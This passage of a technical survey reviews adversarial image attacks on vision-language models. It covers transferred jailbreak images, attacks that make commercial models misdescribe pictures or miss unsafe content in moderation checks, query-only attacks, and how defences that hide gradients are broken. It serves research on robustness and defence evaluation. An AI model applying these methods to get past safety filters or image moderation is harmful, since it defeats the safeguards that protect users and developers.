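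Real attacks show similar diminishing returns. With one substitute model, the attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded against six commercial models in 60.0% of cases on average. The average rose to 70.3% or 74.9% with two substitutes (depending on which two), 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

Attackers can also average gradients over altered views of the image, such as random crops and shifts. Part of any gradient depends on how the pixels line up with the patches the encoder cuts the image into. That part changes from view to view and tends to cancel out, while the part that depends on what the image shows tends to remain.

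Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tested this with an attack called M-Attack, which moves an image's vector towards that of a chosen target picture. When they always compared whole images, the altered image matched the target picture best on the substitutes but succeeded least often on commercial models. Using random crops weakened the match on the substitutes but raised the success rate on commercial models. Shifts and rotations also helped, but changing the colours did not. Using one substitute instead of three cut the success rate by about 40%.

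### Early attacks on closed models

Zhao's group applied this strategy to vision-language models in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They used public encoders such as CLIP and BLIP as substitutes and chose a sentence for the target model to produce. The attack moved the image's vector towards the vector of either the sentence or a picture that matched it. According to Li and colleagues, using a picture worked better, and later attacks adopted this method.

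The images transferred to open models such as MiniGPT-4. Conditions favoured transfer, because open models of that period reused the same few encoders. When Li and colleagues tried the same attack on commercial models in 2025, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it succeeded for at most 2% of images on GPT-4o and at most 1% on Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

In 2023, Dong's group attacked Google's Bard, a closed product, with images built on several substitute models. Li and colleagues report that 22% of the images succeeded and that Bard rejected another 5%. Fox and colleagues cite the study as evidence that safety filters for text don't protect a model's image input. When Li and colleagues later tested the same attack on other models, it succeeded on 9% of images with GPT-4o, 4% with Gemini 2.0 and 5% with Claude 3.5. These rates are not directly comparable with the original 22%, because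 the two studies scored success differently.

### Jailbreak images on more than 40 models

These early attacks changed how a model described a picture. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether images that overcome refusal also transfer. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built. The models combined encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP with language models such as Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, so the researchers could check whether sharing a particular component affected transfer.

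Each attack optimised one image to make a model answer a set of harmful requests, with no limit on how much the image could change. The researchers then tried the image with new requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 to 5 for being both harmful and useful to the person asking, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100%. A nonsensical answer therefore earned no credit, even if it didn't refuse the request.

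In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, the image always worked on the attacked model and took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The image did not transfer to any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Changing the starting image or the set of requests did not affect these results.

Attacking eight models together did not help the images transfer to other models. For each of three groups of eight, Schaeffer and colleagues found an image that worked on every model in the group but on none outside it. Finding an image for eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model.

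They then looked for transfer between models that were nearly identical:

| Target | Average rating under attack | Average rating without attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | about 87.5% | – |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | 40–60% | about 15% |
| Same model, trained three times as long | about 40% | about 30% |
| Same starting weights, connector trained first | no transfer | – |

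The longer the model trained after the attack, the less effect the image had. Attacking eight close relatives of the target together did produce strong transfer, with ratings close to the maximum. Even then, the image failed on the model whose connector had been trained first. In the linear example, this corresponds to close relatives sharing a large c, while the unrelated models behave as if c were near zero.

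One of the two explanations Schaeffer and colleagues suggest is the connector between the encoder and the language model. If the connector is first trained alone, it starts the main training with different weights. That single change was enough to prevent transfer, so the way image vectors enter the language model seems to matter a great deal.

The other explanation is that the attacker has too much freedom. A 512 by 512 colour image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible versions, compared with roughly 10¹⁰⁰ for a 20-token text suffix. So many images jailbreak any given model that nothing steers the search toward one that also works on other models. This fits the finding that eight models are as easy to attack as one. But the number of possible images cannot be the whole explanation. Many of M-Attack's images transfer, even though a 224 by 224 image with a budget of 16/255 still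 has about 10 to the power of 229,000 possible versions.

Niu's group had earlier reported more success, claiming that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the group counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. The group's success rate for LLaVA, about 25%, was close to the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found for their own models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the group's example requests without an image, it produced almost the same answer.

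Adversarial images seem to transfer between some older models. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that images built on InstructBLIP succeeded on MiniGPT-4 for 61.2% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 47.9% for images trained to make a model continue toxic text, which was Qi and colleagues' approach. However, the two models are closely related, since versions of both combine Vicuna with the same type of encoder, and MiniGPT-4 was already easy to attack.

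Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out transferable jailbreak images. They write that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and that better constraints on the image might change the result.

### UltraBreak

UltraBreak, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026), adds such constraints. It builds a single image on one substitute, Qwen2-VL-7B. During the search, it randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also replaces the usual sentence loss with one that rewards words close in meaning to the chosen answer, because many wordings would serve the attacker equally well.

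The average success rates on five other open models were well above those without an attack:

| Set of requests | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.1% | 58.5% |

A language model judged whether each answer met the harmful request. UltraBreak also rewords the request to encourage compliance, so the image accounts for only part of the gain. On AdvBench, the rewording alone raised the success rate against LLaVA-1.6 from 21% to 91%, and adding the image raised it only to 93%.

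Cui and colleagues removed parts of the attack to measure what each contributed. On SafeBench, with four of the five other models, the results were:

| Version of the attack | On the substitute | Average on four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded request, no image | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| Image without the constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% |
| Constraints, but the usual sentence loss | 72.4% | 55.8% |
| Full attack | 81.6% | 71.8% |

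The unconstrained image did best on the substitute model but clearly worse than the full attack on the other models, as one would expect if it had overfitted. The constraints lowered performance on the substitute by 8 points and raised it on the other models by 20. They also produced patterns resembling letters in an image that otherwise looked like noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that such patterns transfer because vision-language models generally learn to read text in images.

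Their tests also include an attack that failed to transfer. The joint image-and-text attack from *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests on the substitute but only 20.0% on the other models, which was half the rate for those models without any attack. Its near-gibberish suffix may have spoiled some answers that the models would otherwise have given.

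Results on commercial models were much weaker. The average success rate rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3%:

| Model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |

Judging by the percentages, each model appears to have been tested on about 50 requests, so each gain is only five to seven requests. Any one gain could be due to chance, though all three together probably are not. The three models are small versions of their developers' models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. In a separate test on open models, larger targets were generally harder to attack, so success on the developers' largest models may be even lower. Larger substitutes, however, produced images that transferred better.

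UltraBreak therefore shows that Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result depended partly on how they built their images. It does not show that an image built on an open model can reliably jailbreak a leading commercial one. JailBound's higher transfer rates don't show this either, because JailBound also altered the text and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

### False descriptions on commercial models

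Attacks that change what a model sees have done far better. In the 2025 study, M-Attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and made GPT-4o describe the chosen target picture for 95% of 100 images. The rate was 78% for Gemini 2.0 and 29% for Claude 3.5.

Nie and colleagues published O-Attack in September 2026 and compared it with M-Attack, using the same three substitute models and the same budget for both. Across ten commercial models, O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average and M-Attack in 36.2%. O-Attack's lowest rate was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, and its highest was 85.7%, on xAI's Grok. Some of the ten, including MiMo V2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have downloadable weights, but the attack did not use them.

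The two studies tested different generations of the leading models:

| Developer | M-Attack in 2025 | M-Attack in 2026 | O-Attack in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% (GPT-4o) | 29.1% (GPT-5.4) | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 78% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 38.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Anthropic | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 42.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 81.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

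Both studies had a language model score the answers from 0 to 1, but the 2025 study counted a score above 0.3 as a success, while the 2026 study required more than 0.5. The stricter threshold may explain part of the fall from 95% to 29.1%, so the fall can't be attributed to progress by OpenAI alone. The rate for Anthropic's models rose despite the stricter threshold. The newer Claude model may be easier to fool with this attack than the older one, although the studies also used different target pictures.

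Success depends heavily on the budget. O-Attack's average success rate across six of the ten models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, the rate ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. White-box attacks work with much smaller budgets. For example, Schlarmann and colleagues could make LLaVA-1.5 write a chosen sentence every time at 2/255.

More reasoning did not consistently lower the success rate when Nie and colleagues ran O-Attack against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% at high effort. Li and colleagues had similar results in 2025 with M-Attack, which fooled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 94% of cases, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. They suggest that models reason only in text, and that the reasoning and non-reasoning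 versions of a model have similar vision components. If so, a model that reasons for longer still starts from the same altered image vectors.

### What counts as a false description

Nie and colleagues scored an attack by having the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target picture, then having a language model rate how similar the two descriptions were. The rating instructions assign 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions with the same general theme. Meeting the 2026 threshold therefore requires roughly the right subject, whereas a related scene was enough to meet the 2025 threshold.

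The scorer seems to pass few images by accident. Two older attacks in the same comparison averaged only 2.1% and 0.6% on the ten commercial models, so unrelated descriptions rarely score above 0.5. These low rates are weaker evidence of how well the older attacks work, because one of them, AnyAttack, probably worked badly in the new setup. It reached 42% on GPT-4o in the 2025 study but only 3.3% on LLaVA-1.6, an old open model, in 2026.

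A description can score above 0.5 and still include parts of the original picture, because the scorer is instructed not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the other description. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original picture shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Several models described sheep inside a red vehicle, sometimes with the boat maker's name on it, and a few called the picture surreal or edited. Such an answer could count as a success even though it would make a user suspicious.

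Measured success depends on the threshold used. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, choosing several keywords by hand for each target picture and checking how many appeared in the description. M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o, but 82% of descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% contained at least half, and 13% contained all of them. Nie and colleagues varied their own threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. O-Attack outperformed the rival method they compared it with over most of that range, but its success rate on many models was close to zero at the strictest thresholds.

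Nie and colleagues also tested O-Attack without the similarity score, by asking six commercial models ordinary questions about photographs. The attack lowered the models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. It therefore did make them misread the photographs, although their wrong answers didn't necessarily match the target picture.

### Changing what a model sees and overcoming refusal

O-Attack's success is consistent with the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues report, because the two attacks have different goals. To make a model describe a marina, an attacker only has to alter a picture so that its vectors resemble those of a real marina. The rest of the model then works as trained. Every vision-language model has to recognise marinas, so training pushes different models towards similar features.

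A jailbreak image has to make the language model do something its training discourages. No particular scene reliably has that effect, so the search tends to find unusual vectors that happen to disrupt one model's refusal. Training doesn't push different models to respond to those vectors in the same way.

Results from models with a shared encoder support this explanation. Schlarmann and colleagues' adversarial images spoiled captions on both OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which have different connectors and language models. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, although the attack put no limit on changes to the image.

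Technique probably also explains some of the difference. M-Attack and O-Attack average over altered views, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not do, and UltraBreak's results show that random shifts and rotations also make jailbreak images more effective. None of these studies pursued both goals with the same substitutes, the same targets and equally strong methods, as a fair comparison would require.

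An attacker can also defeat some safety measures without overcoming a model's refusals. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check pictures for illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude. In one case, a model approved a violent picture because it saw people walking near a wall.

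## Attacks that see only the model's answers

An attacker without the weights can also query the target model directly, submitting a series of altered images and using each answer to choose the next image. The attack then doesn't need to transfer from another model, but the developer can see every failed attempt, and each answer provides much less information than a gradient would. The attacker can measure small changes in the loss if the service returns probabilities, but if it returns only text, most small changes to an image leave the answer unchanged.

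Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, treat these as separate kinds of attack and note that deployed systems rarely give out their scores. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *B-AVIBench*, similarly note that attacks that need probabilities may be impractical against closed vision-language models.

### Estimating a slope from two queries

Suppose the service returns enough for the attacker to compute the loss L for a chosen answer. The attacker draws a random direction Δ, with an entry of +1 or −1 for each pixel value. They then submit two images, one moved a tiny distance h along Δ and the other moved equally far the opposite way. The difference between the two losses, divided by 2h, is the slope along Δ. Multiplying that slope by Δ gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

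ĝ = Δ · [L(X + hΔ) − L(X − hΔ)] / 2h

Each estimate is mostly wrong, but the estimates average to the true gradient. For example, suppose an image has only two values and the true gradient is (3, 1). The slope along (1, 1) is 4, which gives the estimate (4, 4). The slope along (1, −1) is 2, which gives (2, −2). These average to (3, 1).

With 338,688 pixel values, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Even after the attacker has used the two queries to find which way along Δ the loss rises, the average cosine between the rising direction and the true gradient is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.0014, where n is the number of pixel values. Averaging the estimates from m directions raises the cosine to roughly √(m/(m + n)). Reaching 0.1 takes about 3,400 directions, or 6,800 queries, and 0.5 takes about 226,000 queries. A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from one forward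 and one backward pass.

The attacker can also skip the averaging and take many poorly aimed steps. In the earlier linear model, a step of 1/255 along the gradient's signs changes the score by 1.3, while a step along a random pattern of signs changes it by 0.0018 on average. The rest of the random step doesn't help but still uses up the budget. With a budget of 32/255, this search would level off at about 3% of the white-box effect, because its random steps keep undoing earlier progress. Smaller steps would get further, but more slowly.

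Real attacks use fewer queries by choosing directions more cleverly. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) reports that its method made three open vision-language models (InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and VPGTrans) describe photographs incorrectly.

### Queries and gradients compared on MiniGPT-4

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, January 2026) uses slope estimates to build jailbreak images. Like Qi and colleagues' white-box attack, its attack, ZO-SPSA, seeks an image that makes a small set of harmful sentences likely. At each step, ZO-SPSA estimates the slope along one random direction and keeps only the signs of the estimate. Each step therefore moves every pixel value up or down in a random pattern, or in the opposite pattern if that lowers the loss.

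They compared the two attacks on MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful requests in four categories:

| Budget | Attack | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | White-box | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 16/255 | Queries | 50.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 32/255 | White-box | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| 32/255 | Queries | 61.5% | 71.4% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
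| 64/255 | White-box | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| 64/255 | Queries | 92.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| No limit | White-box | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| No limit | Queries | 80.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

The white-box attack led in all four categories at 32/255, but the query attack led in two at 64/255. With so few requests per category, many of these differences could be due to chance.

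The comparison also seems to mix two ways of scoring. With a limit of 16/255 and with no limit, the white-box figures match to the decimal those that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so Guan and colleagues probably copied them. Qi and colleagues judged answers by hand, while GPT-4o judged those from the query attack. Guan and colleagues' main text gives the query attack's success rate as an average over ten answers per request, but their appendix counts an attempt as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful, which would favour the query attack.

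ZO-SPSA used 50,000 forward passes, compared with 5,000 steps for the white-box attack. (The paper also calls these 50,000 iterations, which would mean 100,000 passes.) In a separate test on 100 requests, building the image took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP (83% success), 19.4 for LLaVA (73%) and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4 (60%). When Guan and colleagues timed both attacks on the same task, the query attack took 22 to 55 hours and the white-box attack 3 to 9. The query attack used less memory because it has no backward pass, needing about half as much on two of the models.

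The queries may not have contributed much to the attack's success. Guan and colleagues also measured how often LLaVA continued a text with toxic content. The rate was 9.2% without an attack, 61.4% with an image built on LLaVA itself, 61.5% with one built on MiniGPT-4 and 61.6% with one built on InstructBLIP. If the search had fitted the image to the model it queried, the image built on LLaVA should have produced the highest rate. Qi and colleagues' white-box images did work best on the models they were built on.

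Running the search for longer didn't reliably help either. In a version with directions of +1 and −1, apparently tested on MiniGPT-4, the toxic share was 34.8% without an attack, 42.2% after 5,000 steps, 49.7% after 30,000 and 35.2% after 40,000. These results would make sense if the images worked largely as noise, which can disturb any model. Guan and colleagues could have tested this by comparing their images with random noise of the same size, but they didn't make that comparison, although they did compare them with clean images.

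The attack by Guan and colleagues uses the probability of a chosen harmful text as its loss, although they describe it as needing only inputs and outputs. Many commercial services do not return that probability. Even a service that reports probabilities for the words the model wrote would not be enough, because the model would not normally write the chosen text. All three targets in the study were open models running on the researchers' own hardware.

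### Walking along the decision boundary

When the target returns only its decision, a small change to an ordinary photograph usually reveals nothing, because the decision stays the same. Brendel and colleagues therefore start from the other side. Their Boundary Attack begins with an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph:

1. Start from random noise that the model mislabels or, for a targeted attack, from any picture with the chosen label.
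2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong, otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until no further progress is possible.

The image ends up moving along the decision boundary toward the original. The attack adjusts its step sizes along the way. Close to a flat boundary, about half of all small sideways steps should leave the image misclassified, so if far fewer do, the steps are too long.

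In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only the cat, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial recognition systems from the company Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the names the systems returned. Most of these attacks needed larger image changes than attacks on public classifiers did, and some left slightly visible noise.

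The Boundary Attack's final perturbations are about as small as those of white-box attacks, but finding them takes far more computation. On an ImageNet classifier, they were about a third shorter than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 15% longer than DeepFool's. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes per image, Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward. These counts are for running each attack until it stops improving, but the Boundary Attack can reach a nearly invisible change much sooner.

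The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step, because it simply discards it. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their method repeats three operations:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Nudge it in many random directions and use the answers to estimate which way the boundary faces.
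3. Jump in that direction, away from the boundary, halving the jump until the model gets the image wrong.

The estimate in the second operation is

v = (1/B) · [φ(X + δu₁) · u₁ + … + φ(X + δu_B) · u_B]

where u₁ to u_B are random directions of length 1, δ is the size of the nudge, and φ is +1 if the model gets the nudged image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. Each answer acts as a vote for or against its direction. With 100 directions, the number used at the start, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the estimate has an average cosine of only about 0.02 with the true direction. That is still ten times better than a single random direction.

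This works only very close to the boundary, because random directions are nearly parallel to it in high dimensions. In the picture with 338,688 values, a nudge of length 1 typically moves the image only 0.0017 towards or away from a flat boundary. If the image is 0.01 from the boundary, practically every nudge gets the same answer, so the votes contain no information. The search in the first operation therefore has to be precise.

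Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives the median length of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Boundary Attack, chosen label | HopSkipJump, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

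For scale, changing every value in such a picture by 8/255 gives a change of length 12.2. HopSkipJump finds a smaller change within 1,000 queries when any wrong label counts as success, but needs many thousands when the attacker chooses the label. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack makes the model give a chosen label with changes of average length 0.96, which HopSkipJump could not match within 25,000 queries.

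### When the answer is a sentence

A vision-language model returns a sentence instead of a label, so the attacker first has to decide which sentences count as failures. In B-AVIBench, an attack succeeds when the answer scores zero on the task's usual measure. Zhang, Shao and colleagues tested 14 open models this way, with at most 1,500 queries per image. They added increasing random noise until the model failed, then used the remaining queries to shrink the perturbation with the Boundary Attack or a newer method, SurFree.

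The average success rate was 50%, ranging from 14% for OpenFlamingo to 91% for MiniGPT-4. These rates depend entirely on the initial noise, because the later walk only shrinks perturbations that already work. On visual perception tasks, the Boundary Attack reduced the average length of the perturbation from 24.6 to 10.9, and SurFree reduced it to 2.1. The study shows that 1,500 queries can shrink the noise considerably, but not whether they can make a model fail on an image when the initial noise did not.

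MiniGPT-4's result also shows how unstable answers can distort such a test. On the perception tasks, attacks on it always succeeded, and the average perturbation length after SurFree was 0.00, so practically unaltered pictures counted as adversarial. The model may sometimes have answered wrongly without any attack, for example because the software samples its words at random. If so, an attacker who relies on yes-or-no answers would have to repeat each query to know which side of the boundary an image is on.

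The attacker can score the model's answer by how close it is to the sentence they want, which gives more information than checking whether the two match. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* uses a text encoder to turn both sentences into vectors, takes their similarity as the score, and estimates the score's gradient from random changes to the image. The search starts from an image built on a substitute model, and the added queries made the attack more effective. One weakness is that a small change to the image may leave the answer's wording, and therefore the score, unchanged, in which case the query provides no information about the gradient.

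Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, reduce the number of pixels to search. Their attack, HardPatch, divides the picture into 49 squares, blanks out each in turn, and notes which ones change the answer most. It then alters at most four of those squares, using the same kind of similarity score. The November 2026 paper compares attackers with different access:

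| Attack | What the attacker sees | Success rate | Reported queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | weights | 93% | 20 |
| PGD | weights | 91% | 10 |
| Grey-box attack | some components | 85% | 50 |
| HardPatch | text only | 81% | 150 |
| NES, a slope-estimating attack | probabilities | 72% | over 1,000 |
| Noise over the whole picture | text only | 69% | 300 |

The order is plausible, since more access mostly goes with more success, but the query counts for HardPatch are inconsistent with the settings the paper describes. Each square gets 100 steps with 200 random changes per step, which is 20,000 queries for one square and 80,000 for four. At the paper's speed of about 0.1 seconds per answer, one square would take more than half an hour, but the paper gives the total time as 3 to 10 seconds in one place and 2.4 minutes in another.

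Ai and colleagues also tried HardPatch on GPT-4V and Claude 3.5. The models' answers had an average similarity to the chosen answer of 0.76 and 0.77, respectively, just below the 0.8 required for success on other models. The number of queries these attacks need on vision-language models is poorly known. The best-documented counts, tens of thousands of queries to produce a chosen label, come from image classifiers.

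Boundary walks are also of little use for jailbreaks, because they must start from an image that already makes the model answer the forbidden request. An attacker with such an image has already succeeded, and the walk would only make the image look more like an ordinary photograph.

### Images made without optimisation

Some attackers use neither gradients nor repeated queries. Images made without optimisation, such as pictures of written text, can work better than optimised ones. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested pictures of text on 750 harmful requests. The open model Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to 48% to 58% of them, depending on the model's size, compared with 9% to 14% for HADES, an earlier attack that optimises its images. The study didn't compare pictures of text with the strongest transferred gradient attacks,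 such as UltraBreak. For attacks on text, Nasr and colleagues likewise generally prefer methods that don't use gradients.

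## Defences, and why they are tested with full access

PGD succeeds only if an adversarial image exists within the budget and the gradient leads to it. A defence can therefore make PGD fail either by removing such images, which makes the model robust, or by only spoiling the gradient, which leaves the images in place. A tester who only runs PGD and reports the accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

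### Hiding the gradient

Rounding the input is an easy way to hide a gradient. The invented linear model from earlier multiplies each of 338,688 pixel values by a weight of size 0.001. Suppose the defender first rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

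But an attacker who moves every value by 8 in the harmful direction still changes the score by about 10.6, the same as without the defence. About half the values cross a rounding threshold and jump by 16, while the rest stay where they were, so the average shift is still 8. The defence has hidden the gradient but barely moved the decision boundary.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for this problem in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access, but offered no proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Three of the seven, each tested at a budget of about 8/255, show different ways of hiding the gradient:

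| Defence | Why the gradient is little use | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | it turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | the calculation changes every time | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | it cleans the picture through a very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

### Getting a usable gradient back

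Write h for the step that the defence adds, so that the model computes F(h(X)). If h cleans or rounds the picture, its output is close to its input. The attacker can therefore pretend, when working backwards, that h does nothing:

forwards: compute F(h(X)) exactly

backwards: ∂F(h(X))/∂X ≈ ∂F(Z)/∂Z, at Z = h(X)

In the rounding example, this recovers the model's weights, which are the gradient the defence had hidden. For real networks it only approximates the gradient, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. They found it important to keep the real h in the forward pass, because using the approximation in both passes made the attack far weaker or useless against some defences.

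If the defence is random, a single gradient describes only one random draw, and the next draw may be quite different. The attacker averages over several draws, t₁ to t_k:

gradient ≈ (1/k) · [∇L(F(t₁(X))) + … + ∇L(F(t_k(X)))]

Averaging over ten random draws per step was enough to defeat a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Averaging also reduced accuracy to zero against random resizing, even when an image counted as broken only if the model got it wrong all ten times. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible".

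Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a hidden gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker with less access does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these signs means that the attack needs improving, even if nobody has added a defence. For instance, the earlier comparison of LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision showed the third and fifth signs, probably because its attack was weak. The absence of all five signs proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide gradients without showing these signs, although researchers had started to use the list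 as a sufficient test.

### Why testers assume full access

An attack can miss adversarial images, so the robust accuracy a tester measures with it is at or above the true figure. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker with less access can, so the best attack with full access gives an estimate at least as close to the true figure.

This is why defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues also recommend combining several attacks, as AutoAttack later did. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images, with no overlap. The model appears 50% robust when tested with either attack alone, but its robust accuracy is zero.

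Adaptive tests can still miss weaknesses in a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that testers cannot automate such attacks. The robustness measured under an adaptive attack is therefore only an upper limit on a defence's true robustness.

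One objection to testing with full access is that many real attackers know much less. More than half of the attack studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated assume black-box access. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which studies defences for CLIP, builds its adversarial images on the undefended public model, then runs them through the defended one. It calls this realistic because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know what a company has added to it.

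A test that hides the defence from the attacker measures the defence's secrecy as well as its strength, so the result no longer applies once attackers learn how the defence works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns malicious instructions hidden in the material that Google's model reads, gives this reason for using adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the weights, but argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries.

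Hiding gradients may not stop even attackers with less access. In the developers' tests, a model combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training was 80% accurate under their own white-box attack, but only 67% accurate on adversarial images made using a different model.

Malik and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of test. They gave LLaVA a hardened vision encoder called FARE and scored its captions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, getting about 118 on unaltered photographs. With a budget of 8/255, adversarial images built on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered the score only to 114.1, while images built on the hardened model itself lowered it to 19.1. The score of 114.1 gives a fair estimate of the damage from an attacker who has only ordinary CLIP. But it is little evidence of the hardened model's robustness, and attackers can use FARE as well because its weights are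 also public.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences held up against Athalye and colleagues' attacks, and both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues solves

minimise over θ: average over (X, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(X + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights. For each batch of training images, the developer first keeps the weights fixed and uses PGD to look for the worst perturbations. They then keep those perturbations fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradients instead of one.

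In a linear model, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can lower the score of the correct label by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises L(score − ε‖w‖₁). Suppose certain pixels are on average 2/255 brighter than normal in pictures of cars and 2/255 darker in pictures of buses. Ordinary training gives these pixels weight because they help to tell the two apart. But an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can make them 2/255 darker than normal in a picture of a car, which the model counts as evidence for a bus. Adversarial training therefore pushes their weights towards zero.

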